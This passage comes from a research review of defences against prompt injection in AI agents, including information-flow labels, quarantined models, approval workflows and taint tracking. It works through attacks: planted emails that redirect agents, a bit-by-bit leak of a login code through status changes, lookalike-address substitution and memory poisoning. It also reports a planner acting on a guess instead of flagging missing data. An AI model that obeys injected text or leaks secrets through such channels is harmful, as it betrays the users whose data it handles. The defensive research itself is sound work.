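The zeros also depend on how Costa and colleagues counted successful injections. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 3 against FIDES with checks and 20 against the basic agent with checks. Costa and colleagues examined these cases by hand and excluded them for three reasons. In some, AgentDojo recorded a success when the agent requested a tool, even though the policy blocked the call. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. The rest changed only the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular place to visit.

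Excluding the blocked calls is clearly right, but excluding the false recommendations is harder to justify, because a user might act on one. FIDES labels such text as untrusted, so an application could warn the user or withhold it. The zero means that no attack made the agent take an action the policy forbade. A correctly working monitor should have produced this result, given how Costa and colleagues had labelled the benchmark's data.

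### How many tasks the agent can still complete

With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50.0% of the tasks, and the basic agent completed 41.9%. Costa and colleagues report this difference of about 8 percentage points as an 8% improvement. The difference was largest in Slack, where FIDES completed 47.6% of the tasks and the basic agent completed 20.0%.

In Travel, FIDES scored 41.0%, compared with 73.0% for the basic agent. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allowed even in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential data leaked. The checks therefore did not lower the basic agent's score, but FIDES still had to work with hidden values, which GPT-4o often handled badly.

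GPT-4o made some simple mistakes, such as confusing variable names or requesting information it didn't need, which made its context untrusted. It also used the quarantined model correctly in some runs but not in others. Costa and colleagues had given it long instructions on handling variables, which they refined on Workspace tasks and reused elsewhere. These affect only how useful the agent is, because the policy checks apply whether or not the model follows the instructions.

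Some completed tasks were lucky guesses. In Travel, the strict version sometimes recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a Banking task, the user asked for a password change if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see dates and amounts but not descriptions, and it changed the password because one amount was large. The policy allowed the change because the planner had read only trusted values. A planner that cannot read the relevant text may act without it instead of reporting that the text is needed.

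With checks on, FIDES had a mean completion rate of 50.2% under attack, almost the same as without an attack. Attacks lowered the completion rate of the basic agent without checks from 84.3% to 72.0%.

### The 6.3% figure and the gain with o1

In their introduction, Costa and colleagues say that hiding and revealing information lowers task completion by only 6.3% when policy checks are off. They do not name the model there, but later in the paper they say the figure is for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. For GPT-4o, the difference is 23.7 percentage points. The averages for both models confirm that the 6.3% refers to o1.

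| Model and setting | Basic agent | FIDES | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 84.3% | 60.6% | −24 |
| o1, no checks | 84.0% | 77.6% | −6 |
| GPT-4o, with checks | 41.9% | 50.0% | +8 |
| o1, with checks | 44.4% | 60.8% | +16 |

The basic agent did about equally well with either model, but FIDES did much better with o1. This suggests that much of FIDES's performance loss with GPT-4o came from the model's trouble with variables, which a better model can reduce. With checks on, switching to o1 doubled FIDES's advantage over the basic agent to 16 points.

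Costa and colleagues conclude that FIDES approaches the performance of a human oracle, a planner that always makes the best choice, but their evidence is uneven. They expected a perfect planner to complete every task in which the content does not determine the next action, which is about 56% of tasks in Banking, 57% in Slack, 90% in Travel and 95% in Workspace. With checks on, FIDES with o1 came close in Banking (56.2%) and Slack (54.3%) but not in Travel (68.0%) or Workspace (64.5%), although o1 completed only 70.0% of Workspace tasks even as an unprotected basic agent.

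Both models are now old, so these percentages do not describe an agent built today. Kolluri and colleagues later tested FIDES with two newer OpenAI models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because an agent with policy checks has to finish its task without help, while the unprotected agent takes every action unchecked. Many real products instead ask a person to approve consequential actions.

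Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed. The basic agent asked before every consequential action, while the other agents asked only when a call broke the policy. With o3-mini, the agents completed similar shares of AgentDojo's tasks. Over all the tasks it completed, the basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, compared with 32.4 for a basic agent with labels and 18.8 for FIDES. With nobody available to approve actions, the basic agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, the basic agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%.

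This is a fairer way to measure what hidden variables contribute, at least for products that already ask for approval. It assumes that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every malicious one. FIDES's advantage would be even greater if people grew careless when they received many requests, as Claude Code's users did.

Hiding untrusted text can also help an agent complete its tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, on WASP, a benchmark that has agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The agent had to post a comment or vote for a post, which does not require reading what other people wrote. On Reddit, injections diverted a basic agent in 36.1% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model, but never diverted Prudentia. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58.3% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 25.0% for the basic agent, because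 injected instructions often confused the basic agent but never reached Prudentia's planner. Few real tasks are this simple, so these results are a best case for the method.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They differ in how much they restrict the agent.

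| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees their results | Any task that is not on the list or requires a response to a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan after an unexpected result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free text from the documents, and comparisons between them |
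| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the planner handles the results by name | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Rewriting the program after reading the data |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details in the prompt that would have improved the answer |

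The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. It suits a customer service agent that can only send a link to the last order or direct the user to a settings page. The model never receives a tool's result, so an injection in the result cannot affect the agent, but such an agent also could not summarise the Project X emails.

Plan-then-execute could handle that task if the manager's address were available when the agent made the plan. The planted email could not add a tool call or change a recipient fixed in advance, but it could change the summary. FIDES is more flexible because the planner chooses each call as it goes. It can look up the manager in a trusted directory and use the result to choose the next call, while the emails stay hidden from it.

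In the map-reduce pattern, an agent that collects invoices uses a separate model to decide whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it cannot affect the decision about any other file. This works well when the agent needs the same small piece of information from many documents. It would work poorly for finding out why a project is late, since the reason may become clear only when several emails are compared.

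Code-then-execute extends the Dual LLM pattern. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the model might write three lines of code that read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses this pattern. Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on results obtained while it runs, whereas a FIDES planner may read a hidden value and then operate under tighter restrictions.

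Context-minimisation deals with text in the user's own prompt, which the other patterns mostly treat as trusted. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The agent first turns the request into a database search. The software then removes the customer's message, so the model that writes the answer receives only the search results. An injection could still distort the search.

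Developers can combine these patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten example applications and find the Dual LLM pattern suitable for five, including a booking assistant and a software engineering agent. They describe designs for these agents and do not measure how many tasks the agents complete.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower purposes instead. FIDES partly answers this concern, because its planner can attempt any task and loses access to tools only when untrusted text enters its context. But the guarantee comes from the restrictions in both cases, and a FIDES agent that has read an untrusted email can do only a narrower range of tasks for the rest of that conversation.

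*Twin Agent* (2026) argues that separating the two models can greatly reduce how much an agent gets done and is not practical for every task. Its own design uses the observation that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long injections. This may allow the planner to see more, but attackers could later find shorter injections that work. The protection from a hidden variable does not depend on the length of the attack.

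The same separation can extend to groups of agents, where one agent's answer may carry an injection to another. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adapts FIDES to such groups by hiding other agents' outputs as well as tool results. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a multi-agent extension of CaMeL that sends tool data through a separate channel from trusted instructions, so the data never becomes part of the receiving planner's instructions.

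### Use in products

An August 2026 SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos states that no mainstream agent software has adopted the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL or the six design patterns. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The article recommends sandboxes, separate storage for credentials and other limits that companies can apply now.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and developers have to turn it on. When it is on, the library by default hides every tool result labelled untrusted from the planning model and provides a quarantined model to process it.

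Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. With hiding on, the main model receives only a reference to the report. With hiding off, it may follow the instruction and read the file, but the file is labelled private, so the policy blocks the public comment. Microsoft's walk-through keeps hiding off, which Microsoft considers easier to understand and debug. Hiding adds a call to a second model, and the main model has to work from summaries.

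A developer who turns FIDES on can also remain unprotected by forgetting to label a tool. The library treats an unlabelled tool's results as trusted and public, so if the email tool had no label, a planted email would reach the planner without tainting its context. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. The quarantined model can also handle only single queries, not longer exchanges, so it suits summaries better than investigations.

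GitHub Copilot has part of this protection, although SC Media lists it among the products without it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about putting FIDES into real software, describes an experimental setting in the command-line version of Copilot that keeps a label for the whole context and checks certain GitHub tools against a policy. The setting does not yet cover all tools or work with other companies' tool servers. As Microsoft describes it, the setting does not hide results from the planner, so it has the over-restriction problem that the Dual LLM pattern was meant to solve.

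SC Media's claim is therefore true of what users of the named products get by default, but not of what developers can build. Microsoft does not report how many developers have turned on either feature.

The preparation required may be one reason adoption has been slow. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to existing tool servers, but for each tool someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that passes labels from the arguments to the results, and choose or write a policy. There would be less work if the companies that run the servers supplied the labels, and Microsoft plans to propose a standard way to do this in MCP. GitHub's server can already label its results, but only coarsely. It marks everything from a public repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted, even though a private repository may contain text that an employee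 copied from a stranger.

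## When untrusted content has to decide the action

Hiding text from the planner works as long as the planner can choose its tool calls without reading that text. Costa and colleagues describe an ordinary request that doesn't meet this condition, in which the agent must read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one asks for a meeting. The planner receives only the name `#read_emails_0`, so it has no basis for deciding whether to call `set_event`.

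### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, ending in one answer, solves it whatever the stored data contains. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to *S*(*d*) for every possible *d*:

*S*(*d*₁) ∩ *S*(*d*₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅.

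Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

The Project X summary is data-independent because the same three calls are right for any mailbox. The agent reads the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result. The meeting task is data-dependent because the agent must call `set_event` if the mailbox contains a meeting request and must not call it otherwise. A planner that sees only a variable name has the same input in both cases, so it can only guess whether to make the call. A better model would not help, because the emails' contents would still be missing from its context.

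Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, most of them in Banking and Slack. In many of the Banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. If the planner reads the file, its context becomes tainted and the policy blocks the payment.

### Answering only yes or no

FIDES can let the planner learn one fact from the emails without reading them. For the meeting task, the calls are as follows.

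1. The planner calls `read_emails` and receives the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be true or false. The software running the model blocks every other output, a technique called constrained decoding.
3. It calls `inspect` to see the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a second hidden variable.
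5. It passes that variable to `set_event`.

Strictly, the answer revealed in step 3 taints the planner's context, because it came from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues therefore add a data type to each label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action when the planner's context contains an untrusted true-or-false value, but not when it contains untrusted free text. They argue that a single true-or-false value is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

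A choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. If the planner lets the quarantined model read emails and choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply, forwarding the email and doing nothing, the emails can add at most two bits to the plan. An attacker can affect which option the model picks but cannot add a new one.

But the number of bits does not measure the possible damage. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a single bit can be enough to steer the planner into a branch the attacker wants. If a user says "pay the invoice if Finance has approved it", a planted email only has to change the answer from no to yes. If the planner asks many such questions, each answer gives the attacker more influence.

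The event details in step 4 can be false too. A planted email could describe a fake meeting or add the attacker to the guest list. A developer could require the guest list to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't invite people whose names appear only in the email.

The risk of a short answer depends on what the agent does with it. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, a quarantined model sorts incoming emails into categories. The program maps the answer to one of a few known tags, relabels the tag as trusted and uses it as the subject line of a reply. A wrong tag does little harm there, but it could do a lot if it determined who received the reply.

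Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without constrained decoding because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it. The results therefore do not measure how well constrained answers resist attack.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

The agent can also ask the user. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues presented in February 2026, supports two kinds of request. Suppose a harmless email contains a list of ten to-do items, each needing a consequential action.

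- With approvals, the planner reads the email and its context becomes tainted. Each of the ten calls then breaks the policy, so the user has to approve ten requests.
- With an endorsement, the user declares the email trustworthy before the planner reads it. The software relabels the email as trusted, and the agent can complete all ten items without asking again.

Endorsement saves nine interruptions, but it requires a harder judgment from the user. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item telling the agent to forward the user's mailbox. A user who approves each action would see the attacker's address in the request, while a user who endorses the email has to notice the extra item in the text. If the user misses it, the agent's context stays trusted and the attacker's text can lead to any action the policy allows in a trusted context, whereas a careless approval lets through only one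 action.

Prudentia's planner can also read untrusted text without asking the user first. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner had to read hidden text but needed no consequential action afterwards, so it accepted the taint and finished without interrupting the user.

The planner needs to know the rules to make such choices, so Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and tells the planner about the labels on its data. Before it reveals a hidden value, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the value and list the calls it expects to make next. The planner can choose badly, but ordinary software decides when an action needs approval, so an injection cannot skip the approval request. An attacker may still influence what the request shows the user, and Kolluri and colleagues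 leave the design of safer requests to future work.

### Counting human interventions

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures of how much an agent depends on people. For one run of a task, let *v* be the number of tool calls that break the policy and so need a person's agreement. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate with at most *k* interventions is

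TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 4 interventions, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 5. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@4 is 75%.

On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with FIDES using four OpenAI models, all now old. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

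| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | HITL load, FIDES | HITL load, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 79.5% of the tasks with at most one intervention, compared with 72.7% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without intervention, so Kolluri and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently lowers the HITL load does not hold for that model. Planning around a policy evidently requires a model that reasons well. The HITL load also excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails the difficult ones can appear to need little help.

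Prudentia's gains require more computation. With o4-mini, it used about six times as many input tokens as FIDES on Banking tasks, though the provider could reuse most of them from a cache at lower cost.

On the WASP benchmark, Prudentia needed no human interventions, while an unprotected agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 2.9 to 3.7 per GitLab task and 1.0 to 1.7 per Reddit task, depending on the model. On GitLab, injections diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of cases but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia completed 72.9% to 85.4% of the GitLab tasks. However, all of WASP's tasks are data-independent. On AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks, Prudentia cut the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load by a factor of up to 2.5.

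### How carefully people approve

Kolluri and colleagues argue that outside enforcement gives agents more autonomy, because software that can recognise safe actions needs to ask the user only about the rest. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code supports this. Users grew careless about its permission requests and approved about 93% of them, but the sandbox cut requests by 84%. The sandbox does not label data, so this evidence supports outside enforcement in general, not Prudentia's method.

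Anthropic's figures do not show whether users judge the remaining 16 requests more carefully. Its usage data suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting helps only if they notice the problem before the action takes effect.

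Other evidence on people's attention is discouraging. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

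Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less. Those who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. These findings are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and they do not establish cause and effect.

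A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

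The autonomy claim therefore holds for the number of interruptions, but the safety of actions that still need approval depends on the person approving them. A developer who doubts that people will stop every malicious action should rely on TCR@0, which counts only tasks that needed no human judgement. Approvals can also catch mistakes that a model makes without being attacked, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks cannot replace approvals for this purpose.

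### Endorsement without asking the user

SA-CUA, the system that Seip and colleagues built, is designed to endorse values without interrupting the user. It protects agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner receives a screenshot with untrusted regions masked. A quarantined model can extract a value from those regions, such as a web address or a software package name, but the value stays hidden until it passes a check.

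Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post.

1. A component that has not seen the name works out from trusted sources what the value should be. The result can be one value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary software compares the name from the forum with this expectation.
3. If they match, the software relabels the name as trusted and shows it to the planner.

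If the trusted sources are sound, an attacker can make the check fail by planting a wrong name but cannot get a name they chose accepted. This property is called robust endorsement. Asking a second model whether `termcolor` is the right package would not provide it, because the text that model examines could contain an argument for accepting the package.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA with two 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. In 78 tasks, the attacker replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. Restricting the quarantined model's answer to an email address does not stop this attack, because the lookalike is also an email address. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attacks succeeded on 38.5% of the tasks against an unprotected agent and on none against SA-CUA. SA-CUA also completed 69.2% of the tasks, compared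 with 60.3% for the unprotected agent.

On ordinary tasks without attacks, SA-CUA did much worse than the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 49.5% of one set of 99 tasks, compared with 91.9% for the unprotected agent. Several tasks required acting on information that no trusted source could confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition mentioned only in the seller's description. The meeting task has the same problem. Software could check the guests against the user's contacts, but only the email shows that a colleague wants to meet on Friday at three.

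The method also relies on the user to list trusted sites and contacts in advance, and Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as a reliable authority although anyone can publish there. Stronger models may need the protection less often, though the test covered only ten difficult attack tasks, too few to estimate a rate. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task without SA-CUA, while Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two of the tasks.

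### When a model decides what may be released

Endorsement determines which text may influence an agent's actions. Declassification raises a similar problem for confidential data, but Prudentia provides no way to request it. Kolluri and colleagues reasoned that whether private information may be shared depends heavily on the situation, so Prudentia asks the user to approve each call instead.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving this decision to a model. Its system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant from people who try to obtain someone's private records without prompt injection. In the paper's example, an agent knows a man's medical diagnosis and his former wife wants it. She asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, or to delete the wrong guesses from a list she provides, which leaves the right ones.

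FlowSeal intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data.

1. It keeps a register of protected records with their owners and permitted readers, and tracks which ones the agent has read.
2. It lets data go to recipients the owner trusts and blocks recipients on a blacklist.
3. For anyone else, it gives a separate model the relevant records and the proposed output. The model must answer SAFE or BLOCKED, and the interceptor acts on the answer.

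Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with a prompt that tells the agent to get consent before answering requests for information. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, the shared-page attack obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items with the prompt and 0.5% with FlowSeal. For the deletion attack, the figures were 75.6% and 2.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best prompt they tested.

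They also prove that no data derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the model wrongly answers SAFE. That exception removes most of the guarantee's value. Software enforces the check, so nobody can persuade the agent to skip it, but whether the data leaks then depends on the model's judgement.

Shim and colleagues measured how much depends on the model's answer by replacing it with a constant. The shared-page attack obtained 24.9% of the items when the answer was always SAFE and 1.3% when it was always BLOCKED, but with BLOCKED the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Under the theorem, there should be no leaks when the answer is always BLOCKED, so the 1.3% presumably reflects scoring errors or a route the interceptor did not cover. FIDES's permitted-flow policy, if applied strictly, would resemble the constant BLOCKED because it needs no model to decide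 but also refuses harmless messages.

The checking model is better protected than a judge that reads the agent's whole conversation, because it sees only the records and the proposed output. But an outsider may be able to dictate part of that output. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests, so their results do not show whether text aimed at the checking model could make it answer SAFE. They acknowledge that the model can miss paraphrased secrets, and that an attacker might split one secret across several messages that each look harmless.

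FlowSeal can also withhold data that it should release. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, the agent delivered the requested records in 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences. The rate was lower mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

Limiting the form of an answer avoids leaving a model to decide what private data to release. Costa and colleagues' typed labels can be used for declassification (releasing private data) as well as endorsement (accepting untrusted data), so a policy could let an agent tell an outsider whether the user is free on Friday at three, but nothing else from the calendar. Each yes-or-no answer would reveal at most one bit, but the agent could not suggest another time.

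## What outside enforcement cannot see, and what is left to the model

An agent that leaks one bit of a secret at a time can reveal all of it if it does so often enough, even when every check on its tool calls works as designed. It can also do harm if someone labelled its data wrongly, the software lost track of what influenced it, or the policy permits the harmful action.

### A code leaked one choice at a time

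Suppose an agent can read a user's six-digit login code and has two tools that take no arguments, one that sets the user's public status to "busy" and one that sets it to "available". An attacker plants an email telling the agent to write the code in binary and, for each digit in order, set the status to "busy" for a 1 or "available" for a 0. Anyone watching the status page can then reconstruct the code, although no tool call contained it. This is an implicit flow, in which the agent's choice of action reveals the information.

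Each choice between two actions reveals at most one bit. To identify one of *N* possible secrets using *n* distinguishable actions, an agent needs *k* choices, where

*n*ᵏ ≥ *N*.

There are 1,000,000 six-digit codes, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9, so an agent can encode any one of them in 20 choices between two actions. If it chose from ten different status messages each time, it would need only six choices.

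An attacker may not need the whole code. The first 17 binary digits leave eight candidates, so an attacker with three login attempts would succeed 37.5% of the time. But login codes often expire within minutes, so the method is better suited to secrets that stay valid for longer. Sometimes the attacker wants only one bit, such as whether a company has accepted a takeover offer.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not block implicit flows, because explicit secrecy covers only the data an action carries. Their permitted-flow policy checks the labels on a call's arguments, so it has nothing to check when the agent calls the status tools, which take no arguments. The trusted-action policy would stop the attack if the developer had classed a status change as consequential, because the agent changes the status after reading the planted email. But an implicit flow doesn't require an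 attacker. If a user asks the agent to show "busy" during medical appointments, the context can stay trusted while the public status reveals when the appointments are.

One remedy is to limit how often the agent can make such choices. Costa and colleagues note that a developer could extend their loop to record the agent's actions and check rules about the whole sequence. A rule might allow at most five status changes after the agent has read the code. There are 63 possible sequences of up to five changes, so an observer would learn just under six bits and still have almost 16,000 possible codes left, though the timing of the changes could reveal more.

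### Labelling decisions as well as data

Another remedy is to label the agent's decisions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, queries to a quarantined model, branches and loops. Software checks the whole plan, then either runs it unchanged or rejects it.

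Suppose a plan contains the branch "if the next digit is 1, show 'busy'; otherwise show 'available'". The checker calculates

*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ ℓ(*p*),

where ℓ(*p*) is the label of the data in the condition and *pc* is the label that already applies at that point in the plan. Every step in either branch then takes on at least the label *pc*′. The condition here depends on the secret code, so both status changes count as secret. The status tools may receive only public information, so the checker rejects the plan.

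Costa and colleagues rejected this level of protection as too restrictive for their loop, but SPA can apply it more selectively. Its planner never reads tool results, and the plan shows which steps depend on which data, so a public step outside the branch keeps its public label.

Errors can still leak information. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated such a leak in their own system, using an error that an attacker could trigger. SPA ends a request when a step fails, so if a step fails only for some secret values, an outsider might learn something about the secret value from whether the later steps ran.

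### Labels that are wrong from the start

All these checks assume that the data is labelled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every labelling system depends on whatever assigns the first labels, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough. They expect real deployments to fail at this step, for example when deciding which part of a message came from which source.

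A user might find a recommended prompt for project summaries on a forum and paste it into the Project X request. The prompt includes an instruction to send the finance director's latest email to an "archive" address that belongs to an attacker. By default, FIDES treats the user's message as trusted and public, its least restrictive label, so the attacker's address also counts as trusted.

The trusted action policy alone would allow the email, but permitted flow would block it because the finance director's email has its own list of readers, which the pasted text cannot change. For sending email in the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues required an action to satisfy only one of the two policies, so this email would go out.

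A developer worried about pasted text should therefore apply permitted flow strictly, at least to the most sensitive data. This protection works no matter who requested the action, as would the network limits that would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise. It does not stop a pasted instruction that involves no confidential data, such as an order to make a payment.

The "public" half of the default label can also be wrong. If a user types a password into a request, the label allows the agent to send it to anyone. Costa and colleagues let developers choose other labels for user messages, so an application could mark the whole message as private, or mark pasted text as untrusted. But users often paste their own notes, and an untrusted label on those could block the actions they asked for.

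Software can also treat data from other sources as more trustworthy than it is. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection classifier finds no attack in it, though they warn against diluting the guarantees this way. Any attack the classifier missed would reach the planner labeled as trusted.

Anthropic gives two further examples. A GitHub connector that a company has checked for malware can still load a project description containing malicious instructions. An agent may also trust a helper agent's answer more than a raw tool result because the answer came from inside the system. The main agent would then trust an injection more if it came through the helper.

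### Paraphrases, decisions and memory

Labels also have to follow data as the agent rewrites, uses and stores it. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) give three examples where they say existing label tracking falls short.

- A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but to reword it. The report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying the note's wording.
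- A poisoned search result claims that a compliance rule requires the agent to send its results to an outside address before running any code. The agent does so. The false rule determines which tool the agent calls, but does not appear in the data it sends.
- An agent saves a confidential financial forecast in its memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report.

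Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's log for these connections after the agent has finished. It first builds a graph that links each tool result to later steps, including steps in other sessions that use saved data. For each risky call, it checks whether the call contains text from an untrusted source, either in the same words or with a similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral text. It treats a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the decision.

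In April 2026, Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The table covers the 200 scenarios in which an untrusted source influences a risky action. The other 200 have no such influence, although many of them also contain both an untrusted source and a risky action.

| How the source influenced the action | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES version |
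|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied its wording | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| The agent used a small part of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| The agent reworded it | 45 | 37 | 34 |
| It changed the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| One session or agent passed it to another | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| It came from a trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 187 | 108 |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios, compared with 106 for the FIDES version. Overall, NeuroTaint was right in 371 of the 400 scenarios and the FIDES version in 202, about as many as random guessing would get right. Cai and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the FIDES version 0.522.

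The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself. Cai and colleagues do not say whether they ran Microsoft's code. They describe their version as inferring influence when a path leads from an untrusted source to a risky call. In the loop Costa and colleagues designed, everything the model writes takes the label of the whole conversation, so rewording cannot remove that label. A tool call made after the agent reads the poisoned search result is also untrusted, and the trusted-action policy would block it.

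The FIDES version also raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks, which suggests that it did not recognise those frameworks' tools. These scenarios account for 40 of its 92 misses.

The false alarms are more informative, because they come from assuming influence wherever it is possible. A system that enforced labels on that assumption would block harmless calls in the same situations. NeuroTaint is more selective, but it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output merely shared a topic with the source.

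NeuroTaint cannot replace enforcement, since it examines an action only after the agent has taken it. Its test for influence on decisions also depends on a model's judgment. The two systems performed about equally well on two older benchmarks that measure whether an agent's actions are unsafe. The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model.

NeuroTaint is more useful for investigating an incident. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has caused an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised call. NeuroTaint uses a log that also includes tool results and the model's written reasoning, so an investigator may be able to trace the call back to the poisoned result.

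### Keeping labels on stored data

The largest gap in the comparison, apart from the few unlabelled sources, was in data passed between sessions or agents. A label that exists only during one conversation is lost when it ends, even if the data stays in the agent's memory. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. An injection in a memory file or in a project's standing instructions is loaded again every time the agent starts.

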